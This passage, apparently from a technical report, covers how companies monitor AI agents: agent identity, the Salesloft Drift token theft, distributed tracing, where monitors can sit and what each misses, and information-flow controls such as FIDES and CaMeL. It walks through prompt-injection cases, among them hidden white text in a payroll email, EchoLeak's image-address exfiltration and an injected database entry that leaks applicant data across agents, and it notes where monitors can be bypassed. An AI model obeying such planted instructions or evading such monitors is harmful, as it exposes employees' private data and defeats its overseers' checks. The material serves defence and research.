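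The paper raises more questions than it answers, including whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. It focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk scheduled for November. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of those comments and an online resource hub. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The centre now takes feedback on a rolling basis and still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". It has not yet written a draft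 project description, which comes before any practice guide.

NIST's blog post, which draws on the comments, argues that organisations should build on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, and that shared logins and permanent keys are old mistakes that agents make worse. Otsuka and colleagues disagree, and conclude that identity infrastructure for agents "must be designed from first principles".

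Otsuka and colleagues partly undercut that conclusion in their survey. They rate SPIFFE as ready for production, find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, and report that the payments company Block already uses the two together. A company with one HR agent can therefore produce the second log line with existing technology. Their conclusion is stronger when authority passes through several agents at different companies, and NIST describes the standards for that as still evolving.

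### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Even when an agent has its own well-recorded identity, someone else may be using it. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to pose as the agent. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by the software firm Salesloft. Many companies that used it had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records.

The intrusion began months earlier. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Salesloft said attackers had access to its account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. They later entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

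From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used these tokens to export data from Salesforce, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

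One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. An attacker logged in to its Salesforce system with the stolen credential on 12 August and spent several days finding out what the system contained. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs and found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

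Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Cloudflare learned that it was affected on 23 August, six days after the export.

The tokens were genuine, so nobody had to deceive Drift's AI model, and Salesforce had good reason to accept requests from Drift. The logs contained clues, including large exports and unfamiliar network addresses. But the first address Cloudflare recorded belonged to Amazon's cloud, which Drift also used, so a company would have needed a list of Drift's exact addresses to recognise it as wrong. Cloudflare recommends accepting connections only from addresses on such a list. It also recommends collecting logs of connections between outside services, which it admits can be difficult.

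Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for its outside integrations every week, which is sensible, but the attackers needed less than five days. Shorter-lived access tokens wouldn't have been enough either, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens. Proof of possession would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the private keys where the attackers couldn't reach them.

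Drift's separate identity made the response easier because Cloudflare could disable the Drift account without locking out its own staff. But on 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The researchers advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, so each customer needed a complete list of what it had connected to Drift.

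## What must be recorded of an agent's actions, and how much can each kind of monitor see?

Once the human-resources agent has its own identity, a log can show that copy 7f3a opened Lind's personnel file for a leave request. The log line doesn't include what led the agent to open the file or what the agent did with the contents. To find this out, the company needs a trace, the linked records of one task from the first request to the last effect. Each monitor can record only what passes its position in the system, so the company also needs to know which actions never reach the trace.

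### A trace of one leave request

A short but useful trace of Lind's request could look like this:

```
task=leave-8812  trace=c41e  delegation=d-5520  sub=j.lind
agent=hr-agent/2.3  instance=7f3a
model=example-4.1  prompt=hr-instructions/14

step parent time      record
s1   -      10:32:01  input     source=staff-portal  author=j.lind
                                text=ref:9001
s2   s1     10:32:03  tool      search_policy("annual leave")
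                                result=ok  text=ref:9002
s3   s1     10:32:07  tool      read_personnel(4471)
                                result=ok  text=ref:9003
s4   s3     10:32:15  proposal  8 days paid, 2 unpaid
s5   s4     10:34:40  approval  by=j.lind
s6   s5     10:34:42  tool      book_leave(2026-10-05, 2026-10-16)
                                result=ok  effect=leave/20931 created
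s7   s5     10:34:44  tool      send_email(payroll-provider, ref:9004)
                                result=ok  effect=mail/88120 sent
```

The lines at the top apply to the whole task. They identify the person who requested it, the delegation that covers it, the agent and the copy that carried it out, and the versions of the model and of the company's standing instructions. An investigator needs those versions to reproduce a fault.

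Each step below has an identifier and records which step led to it. The "ref" numbers point to text in a separate store. Inputs also have a source and an author, which matter most when something goes wrong. In the salary attack from the first section, the trace would contain another input, with the payroll provider's mailbox as its source, followed by forty calls to `read_personnel`. An analyst could open the stored email and find the white text, but the trace would show only that the email was in the model's input when it requested the files. The analyst would need a further test, such as running the task again without the email, to establish that the email caused the requests.

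Notes that the agent saved during earlier tasks need a source and a date as well. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18 as a result. Ordinary tracing doesn't capture how fresh a memory is.

The record must include the arguments and results of tool calls because an agent can make a mistake without causing an error. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns success, so the mistake is visible only by comparing the order of the calls with the request. In the paper's second example, an expenses agent takes steps in a normal order but wrongly classifies a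 sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. A trace must include both the order and the content of the steps for anyone to detect such mistakes, though detecting them automatically is a separate problem.

The effects of an agent's actions are the hardest part to record well. The harness can record a request to send an email, but only the mail server's log shows that the server sent the email. A complete trace therefore has to combine records from several systems.

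### Joining records from different systems

Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow one request through many programs. When Lind's request arrives, the harness generates a trace identifier. Each step gets its own identifier and stores its parent step's. When the harness calls the personnel database, it sends the trace and step identifiers with the request, and the database writes them into its log. The SIEM can then collect every log line with the trace identifier c41e, whichever system wrote it, and put the steps in order.

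This works only if the systems record the information in compatible ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for telemetry, has written conventions for generative AI. It calls each timed step a span and gives the main kinds standard names: `invoke_agent` for a run of an agent, `chat` for a conversation with a model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the data source. It also separates the model that the program requested from the one that responded, so the record can show whether the provider substituted another model. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, also from OpenTelemetry, includes fields for a tool call's identifier, name, arguments and result.

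The lists for agent runs and tool calls have no field for the person the agent is acting for or for an approval. A company can add its own fields, but software from other suppliers won't automatically recognise them. The standard names may also change. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports that the conventions now have their own repository and still have the status "Development". To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry tells developers of older tools to keep using the old version of the conventions unless users choose the new one. A company may therefore find two sets of names in its logs.

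Even so, support for tracing is spreading. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records model outputs, tool calls and handovers between agents by default, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026). *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send traces in OpenTelemetry's format to the monitoring tools they already use. But adding tracing to each new framework is a substantial engineering task, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), and the project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of it under engineers' review.

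Agents also have to pass the identifiers on whenever they hand over a request. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so engineers have to join the logs of every agent a request reached to follow it. If the agents passed on the trace identifier, engineers could follow the request directly.

AgentTrace, the logging framework by AlSayyad and colleagues, uses shared identifiers to connect an agent's actions with its reasoning. It produces three kinds of record:

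- Operational records show when each function in the agent's program starts, finishes or fails.
- Cognitive records contain the text sent to the model, its response, and any reasoning it writes out.
- Contextual records cover requests to databases, websites, files and other systems outside the agent.

All three carry the same trace identifier, so an analyst can match a sentence of the model's reasoning to the database query that followed it. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not be the real cause of the action.

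AgentTrace needs no changes to the agent's code. At start-up it replaces each public function with a wrapper that logs the start, runs the original function and then logs the result or the error. If it can't send the records to a central system, it writes them to a local file. AlSayyad and colleagues designed it so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That suits developers looking for bugs, but a security team might prefer an agent with payroll access to stop when logging fails. The wrappers run in the agent's own process, so an attacker who takes control of that process could disable or falsify the logging. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements.

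### Telling one person's requests apart

A trace identifier shows which step led to which, but it doesn't always show which request authorised a step. Suppose Lind asks for leave and a minute later asks the same agent to correct a home address. Both tasks involve file 4471 and run in Lind's name. If a search times out and the agent starts it again under a new trace identifier, an analyst may be unable to tell which request the second search belonged to.

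Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that this problem is general. Their example has six actions in three office tools, recorded under two trace identifiers. An analyst could assign the actions to two requests by trace identifier or by tool, and the same log would fit both assignments. The result is close to true by definition, since nobody can recover a fact that no record contains. In practice, a system has to attach the delegation to each action as it happens, because investigators can't reliably add it later.

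Mishra and Sharad also simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with trace identifiers missing from 20% to 40% of events. Grouping events by trace identifier recovered a median of 6% of the actions under a delegation when agents searched several systems in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried failed steps. The median was 100% in a third workflow, where all of a delegation's sub-agents shared one trace. The researchers built the simulation to break traces apart, so these figures don't estimate what a real company would lose. Their own method scored perfectly because it records the delegation directly. Both researchers work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs.

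One proposed minimum record has seven fields: the time, an event identifier, the delegation, the user, the agent, the tool and the type of action, such as reading or sharing. A gateway, a checkpoint for the agent's requests, issues the delegation identifier after confirming who the user is. If agents could supply their own delegation identifiers, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to somebody else's request. When the delegation is missing, the gateway writes "unknown" instead of leaving the field out, so that analysts don't mistake a gap in the telemetry for an action that needed no delegation.

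### Volume, personal data and tampering

The additional fields take little space. In Mishra and Sharad's small test deployment, the fields increased the size of an event from 341 to 588 bytes. At that size, 100,000 events a day take up about 59 megabytes.

Text takes up far more space. OpenTelemetry's field for a model's input holds the conversation so far, which the harness resends at each step. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 4 kilobytes of text, recording every input in full would take 5.1 megabytes (4 × 50 × 51 ÷ 2 kilobytes), although only 200 kilobytes of it is new. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards avoids the repetition.

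Engineers often save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to measure how fast a system runs, but it can easily miss an attack. If a company keeps one trace in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of discarding the only trace of an attack.

A full trace also creates a privacy problem. The HR agent's trace would copy Lind's personnel file into the logging system, where engineers with no access to the personnel database could read it. OpenTelemetry therefore advises developers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, and makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional too. With those settings, the salary attack would appear as forty calls to `read_personnel` with no file numbers, and an email with no text. The analyst could get the file numbers from the database's log by matching the trace identifier. But the trace would not contain the hidden instruction,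 which is the only evidence that explains the attack.

For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text outside the trace when volume or sensitive data is a concern, and keeping references to it in the trace, as in Lind's example. The company can then restrict the text to a few investigators while the security team works with the trace every day. It can also delete the text when it no longer has a legal reason to keep it, without losing the record of what the agent did.

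Software can automatically remove some secrets from logs. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, removes API keys, access tokens and other known patterns from its logs before sending them. Keys are relatively easy to find because many have a recognisable format. A sentence about an employee's illness has no such format, so this method can't be relied on to make HR logs safe to share.

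The company also has to protect the records from the agent itself. In the second section, for example, an insider had the software-update agent clean up the firewall logs. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for financial institutions that prevents agents from altering logs. A shared program beneath the agents manages the log, and the agents have no control over storage. The log is append-only, meaning software can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. The shared program also records every request it refuses and the rule that the request broke.

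Fatouros and colleagues have published a plan for evaluating the design but have not validated it in live use. Even a well-built append-only log preserves false entries along with true ones and can't reveal an action that produced no entry. To find false entries and unlogged actions, the company needs a second record from another part of the system.

### Where a monitor can sit

A company can monitor an agent from four main positions, and each would produce a different record of the email to the payroll provider.

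A gateway sits on the network between the harness and its tools. It can read the whole request, including the recipient, the text and any attachment, and block it. One gateway can serve many agents, which makes it convenient to manage. It cannot monitor requests that bypass it.

The harness can check a tool call before carrying it out. It has the tool's name, the arguments and the conversation, so a rule in the harness could compare the email with what Lind asked for. But each harness has its own permission system, so a company that uses several has to configure each one.

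A monitor inside the agent's process, such as AgentTrace or a small policy program, runs when one function calls another. It can inspect the exact values in the call, such as an email address, but it is vulnerable if an attacker takes over the process.

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs have to go through it to open a file or connect to a network. A monitor there can record that the agent's process opened a file and sent data to a certain address. That record doesn't show that the data was a payroll email or that Lind had asked for leave. The monitor also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

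A kernel monitor has to run on the same machine as the agent. If a provider hosts the agent, the customer usually can't install one and has to rely on the traces the provider supplies, such as Anthropic's new exports. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can install a kernel monitor. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could also record internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each token, to help find unreliable answers.

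Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, worked out how many of 15 types of action could be checked under each of eight monitor placements. They defined each type by the route a model's decision takes to its effect. The placements include an agent with no monitor, three gateway arrangements, and a combination of a harness and a gateway. The results below come from analysing the designs, before any experiment.

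| Position | Action types checked, out of 15 | What the monitor can read | Unrelated activity in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 1 to 3, depending on the arrangement | The full request and its headers | Little |
| Harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments and conversation | Little |
| Agent's process | 5 | Argument values | Little |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history | A lot |

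The totals count only the types that a placement always checks. Whether it checks a few others depends on how the company connects its systems. Combining a gateway with the harness gives an analyst more detail about each action but leaves the total at five. Five types go unchecked at every placement above the kernel.

A gateway with a low total may still check most of what an agent does, because the 15 types are not equally common. The HR agent's four tool calls, for example, could all be of the one type that even a basic gateway checks. A coding agent that runs commands on an employee's laptop is likely to use many more types. The company therefore has to compare the monitor's coverage with what each agent can do.

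The table shows why no single monitoring position is enough. A monitor in the kernel covers many types of action but reveals little about what they mean, while a monitor that can read a request in full covers few types. Some tools try to combine the two. Toyoda and colleagues describe one, AgentSight, which intercepts messages to and from the model and matches them with kernel events.

### Testing real monitors against the kernel's record

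Toyoda and colleagues then built all eight placements on rented cloud machines to compare their analysis with real software. They used two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, and several existing monitors, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source gateway agentgateway and the kernel-level monitor ActPlane.

In each run, a script sent the same 15 individual test actions through the harness, with no AI model involved. The actions covered only four of the 15 types in the table. A separate sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened in the kernel. The guardscope software compared that record with the monitor's log and classified each action as checked by the monitor, bypassing the monitor, or prevented by something else, such as a network block.

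Using the kernel's record keeps the result from depending on a vendor's claim about its own product. Before each run, the researchers tried an action that the monitor was supposed to block, and they started the test only after the monitor blocked it. Otherwise a monitor that was still starting up would have appeared to have gaps.

The results for the placements above the kernel matched the analysis for the four types tested. The harness and gateway together checked seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect unchecked. ActPlane also checked seven, allowing six and blocking one, and missed the other eight.

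ActPlane's result is well below what a buyer might expect from the table, because the figure of 13 covers everything a monitor in the kernel could check in principle. An actual product checks only the kernel operations its developers have connected it to, and ActPlane's connections left out more than half of the test actions. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions that the researchers mention trying.

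The two sets of seven actions did not overlap, so the harness, the gateway and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run all three at once. This supports their advice to combine monitors at different levels, and a company may gain much less from adding a second gateway.

The experiment is a limited test of the table. The figures for the other 11 action types rest on analysis alone. The list of types may also be incomplete, since the researchers compiled it in discussion with two AI models and couldn't prove that nothing was missing. They ran OpenClaw in only one placement, a basic gateway. Its totals there matched Pi's, which is encouraging but is little evidence about other harnesses or placements. Nobody tried to evade the monitors. No model chose the actions either, so the test can't measure how often a real agent would do something a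 monitor misses.

In the study, "checked" means only that an action passed a point where the monitor could apply a rule, whether or not the rule was sensible. A gateway in front of the payment system would have checked the €48,000 payment for the office chairs, but without a list of approved bank accounts, it could still have let the payment through.

The study lets buyers ask which types of action a product checks, which is a better question than whether it monitors agents. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing systems, mostly from documentation and source code. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system they counted at the kernel level. Because guardscope is publicly available, a vendor could run it and publish which types of action its product checks.

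A company can also improve coverage by limiting what the agent can do. If the HR agent can't run commands or start other programs, the company has fewer types of action to monitor, and a gateway and the logs of the personnel database and mail server may cover most of the rest. A coding agent can't do its job under those restrictions, so a monitor in the kernel is easier to justify for it, even with the noise.

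## How is access to data watched when an agent does the reading?

A trace can show that a human-resources agent opened a salary file and sent an email a minute later. The security team also needs to know whether anything from the file ended up in the email. Companies mostly control which files employees can open, check what leaves the company, and rely on employees' judgement in between. An agent's judgement is a weaker safeguard, because a hidden instruction can redirect the agent.

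### The usual controls on data

Companies usually classify their data, for instance as public, internal or confidential, and set permissions to match. They log who opens what, and their data loss prevention tools inspect what leaves the company. Agents make all of these controls harder to apply.

Classifications are attached to files and database records, but an agent mostly sends out new text based on what it has read. If the HR agent summarises six confidential appraisals in a chat message, the message initially has no classification.

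Permissions are often broader than they need to be. This does limited harm when an employee with access to 4,000 personnel files opens a few each week, but an agent may search all of them to answer one question. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data. Narrower access helps, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes permission to read data from control over where the data goes next. The HR agent, for example, needs both the salary files and the mailbox to do its job, so limiting its access to those two would not stop it from emailing salary data.

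A log of an agent's reads may contain nothing suspicious even when the agent's answer reveals sensitive information. Suppose an internal finance report shows that the legal team's monthly pay bill rose from €41,200 in August to €46,700 in September. The staff directory shows that one person joined the team on 1 September and nobody left. Someone asks the agent why legal costs went up, and it answers that the new lawyer earns €5,500 a month. The log contains two permitted reads, and neither document includes anyone's salary.

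Data loss prevention tools often look for patterns, such as the format of a card number, so they may miss an amount written in words, like "five and a half thousand a month". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that pattern matching misses paraphrases, and that measuring text similarity fails when the outgoing text is short or heavily reworked. It proposes giving a second AI model both the outgoing message and the records the agent read. This makes paraphrases easier to recognise, but the second model can also make mistakes, and it needs a complete list of what the agent read.

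### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past several data controls in a row. The security firm Aim Security found and named the flaw, and Microsoft disclosed and fixed it in June 2025.

The attack began with an email to an employee, who didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. Its answer would include an image whose web address contained some of the internal data. The employee's browser would request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

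Copilot's permissions worked as intended, limiting it to what the employee was allowed to read, but later controls failed. A filter for injected instructions missed an email that appeared to address its human reader. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft services that could forward a request elsewhere. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

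Each of these controls checked the form of a message or its destination, but none checked where the data in the image's address had come from.

### Information-flow tracking

Information-flow tracking uses what an agent has read to determine where its output may go. Every piece of data carries a label, and software outside the model works out a label for anything derived from it. Before the agent sends anything, a fixed rule compares that label with the recipient. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976.

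Suppose the company classifies information as public, internal or confidential, in increasing order of sensitivity. A task starts at public, then takes the highest level of anything the agent has read during it. Anyone may receive public information. Staff and contracted suppliers may also receive internal information. Only HR officers may receive confidential information.

Okafor, the HR officer, asks the agent to find a date for a first-aid course, check one employee's salary before a promotion, and book the course with a training company that has a contract.

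| Step | Level of the item | Level of the task afterwards | Who may receive an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training company's web page | Public | Public | Anyone |
| Read the staff leave calendar | Internal | Internal | Staff and contracted suppliers |
| Open the salary file | Confidential | Confidential | HR officers |
| Try to email the training company | None | Confidential | The harness blocks the email |

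The rule would block the email whether it gave the salary in figures, words or code, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. But the rule can't detect when combining documents reveals something sensitive. The finance report and the staff directory are both internal, so an answer based on them counts as internal too, even if it reveals the new lawyer's pay.

Three levels are too coarse for many purposes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which can label a document with the set of people allowed to read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may receive text based on both.

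This rule still wouldn't stop the salary attack from the first section, in which a criminal takes over a mailbox at the payroll provider. Suppose each of the forty salary records may go to the employee concerned, Okafor and the payroll provider. Only Okafor and the provider may receive all forty, so the rule would permit the email to the stolen mailbox.

FIDES therefore also labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once the model has read an email from outside, FIDES labels its context (the text it is working from) as untrusted. The policy can then forbid consequential actions, such as sending money or email, until a person approves them. This would block the salary attack, but it would also block ordinary payroll replies.

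FIDES's guarantee covers data passed directly into a tool call, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent books a negotiation course only for people who earn less than a certain amount, the training company learns something about their pay. Costa and colleagues also check policies just before tool calls and treat an answer to the user as harmless. In Copilot, this setup would probably have missed EchoLeak unless Microsoft had also counted loading an image as sending data.

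### When one read blocks the rest of the task

The rule blocks the email to the training company even if it says only "Twelve places on 14 October, please," because the software can't determine which parts of the model's context influenced the message. Reading more public pages doesn't lower the level, so the agent can't write to any supplier for the rest of the task. Researchers call this label creep. If the agent had booked the course before opening the salary file, the email would have gone out.

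*AgentKernel* (2026) compares labelling a whole session with labelling each item the agent remembers. Labelling the whole session is safe, but one untrusted web excerpt then makes most of the agent's memory unusable. Labelling each item is much more practical, but its reliability depends on how accurately the software identifies each item's sources.

It is difficult to judge whether data an agent has read influenced what it did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a FIDES-style tracker on 140 harmless cases in which data did not flow to the output, and the tracker wrongly flagged 94. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced the agent's actions indirectly. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, wrongly flagged one of the 140 and missed three of the 40. But in 14 other harmless cases, where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 and the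 FIDES-style tracker in nine. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs reach an output. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. A company would have to decide whether that risk is acceptable for salary files.

Dividing the work among agents is another option. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, shared among 5 to 20 agents. They counted the calls made under a sensitive label as a rough measure of lost usefulness. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss, as did using more agents, although more agents also meant more connections to monitor. No layout eliminated the loss. The simulation used no AI models, so it shows how labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

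A salary agent with no access to outside email would be a sensible start for the company in the example. It could tell Okafor whether the promotion was in order, while another agent booked the course.

### What the 2025 designs measured

Three designs from 2025 were meant to keep the guarantee while letting agents complete more of their work. Researchers tested all three on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some of which were run with instructions hidden in the data.

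RTBAS uses a screening program to judge which parts of the conversation matter for the next step, then hides everything more restricted than those parts before the model acts. A screening mistake can therefore make the agent less useful, but it doesn't expose the hidden data. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated their policy in 629 test cases using GPT-4o. One other injection was in text they had labelled as trusted, so the system did not track it.

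The version that used an AI model as the screener completed 10% fewer tasks than an undefended agent when there was no attack, and less than 1% fewer when both were under attack. Its completion rate on Slack tasks fell to 22%, because many of them involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. The tests skipped any suspicious call instead of asking a user, so a user who approved legitimate calls could recover some of the loss. On banking tasks, screening raised the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

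Zhong and colleagues also tested for accidental leaks of private data, on 37 tasks they wrote themselves. A system that asked for confirmation before every tool call asked needlessly in 11 of them. RTBAS with the AI screener asked needlessly in three, but failed to ask in four where it should have. These tasks are closer to everyday data loss prevention than the injection tests are, though 37 is a small sample.

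FIDES hides restricted data from the model that plans the task. If a tool returns an untrusted email, the planning model receives a placeholder such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to another tool without reading the email. When the task depends on the email's contents, an isolated model with no tools can read them and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. That answer can still be false, but it cannot contain an instruction, such as one to send forty salary records.

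With policies on, no real attack succeeded against FIDES, whereas 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. The security came from the policies, which also stopped every real attack against the ordinary agent. FIDES's contribution was to complete more work under them, as Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o show:

| Tasks completed when there was no attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
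|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four groups fell from about 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks. Using a better model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, raised FIDES's completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

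CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, with no tools, processes untrusted data when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the data policies before each tool call. Text in an email can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step.

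In later tests, CaMeL was consistently secure, but the share of tasks it completed varied. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of such tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of banking tasks with its data policies switched on, about half as many as the paper's own agent, Randori. All three papers present rival designs, so their versions of CaMeL may not be the best possible.

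In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built on CaMeL and found a smaller loss with newer models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, the approach lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. They had switched off the data policies, so these figures measure only the loss from separating planning from reading. A company that wants to control where salary data goes should expect a further loss.

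Better models also weaken the case for accepting that loss. In the same paper's attack tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every injection without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to the benchmark's attacks, and that the model might not resist attackers who adapt to it. For payroll data, a rule that holds even when the model is tricked is worth some inconvenience.

### Recovering blocked work

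*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the researchers who designed FIDES, argues that the usual comparison exaggerates the drawbacks of these defences. It points out that many companies already require a person to approve consequential actions, so a fair comparison would measure how much an agent can do before it has to ask. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the paper's new agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

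Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so it can choose steps that won't be blocked. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. But someone who vouched for the payroll provider's email might not notice the white text on a white background, so the approval screen would have to display everything the model was about to read.

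APPA, from Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), lets an agent open sensitive or untrusted material in a temporary branch of the task. In Okafor's case, the branch could read the salary file and return only whether the salary was within the range for the new post. The agent could then still email the training company from the main task, if the organisation had decided that suppliers may learn this kind of yes-or-no answer. Somebody has to decide this in advance, because checking the answer's format doesn't make it harmless.

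APPA also checks what a tool is about to read. In one test scenario, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it out in a single call. APPA adds the ledger's label to the agent's current label before the call runs, and blocks the call if the recipient isn't entitled to the data. A monitor that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call and detect the problem only after the email was sent.

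On two benchmarks with three models, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of tasks on the company-workflow benchmark. That fell to 56.5% without temporary branches, and to 35% when the agent received no suggested remedies after a block. Giving the agent safe ways to continue therefore seems to matter as much as the blocking rule. The runs repeated only 44 task designs, so the attack result is encouraging but doesn't show that every attack would fail.

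### Labels that get lost

Delegation between agents can undo CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the entry as untrusted data. However, the coordinator included the entry in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the applicants' details to the outside address.

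Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial benchmark, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. If the HR agent hands work to a payroll agent, it has to pass on the salary file's label as well as the delegation record.

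Ordinary tools can lose labels too. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that sends private data to its own user, which is allowed, and then reads it back through a tool that labels all sent messages as public. The agent could then forward the data to anyone. Tests of a data control should therefore include passing marked data through every mailbox, shared folder and memory store that the agent can both write to and read from.

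A company can start with the labels it already has and run the rule without blocking anything, recording each email the rule would have stopped. If most of those emails are harmless bookings after a salary check, the company can split the task or reorder its steps before turning on blocking. It should still keep permissions narrow, since *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends information-flow labels in addition to least privilege.

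## How is the infrastructure beneath agents watched, and can repairs keep up with the flaws found?

An information-flow rule keeps a salary file inside the company only while the program that enforces the rule is intact. An attacker who can rewrite the harness or steal the credential for the agent's mailbox doesn't need to deceive the model. Security teams therefore also monitor the machines and services an agent depends on, and try to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

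### What each layer can reveal

Suppose the twenty copies of the human-resources agent run on rented cloud machines. Each layer beneath them can give a different kind of warning.

| Layer | What the team watches | A signal worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and containers | Programs that start and files that change | A copy of the agent starts a program that isn't in its approved software image |
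| Cloud settings | Changes to storage, permissions and logging | Somebody makes the folder of stored traces public |
| Secrets | When and from where programs use keys and passwords | A machine outside the agent's network uses the payroll key |
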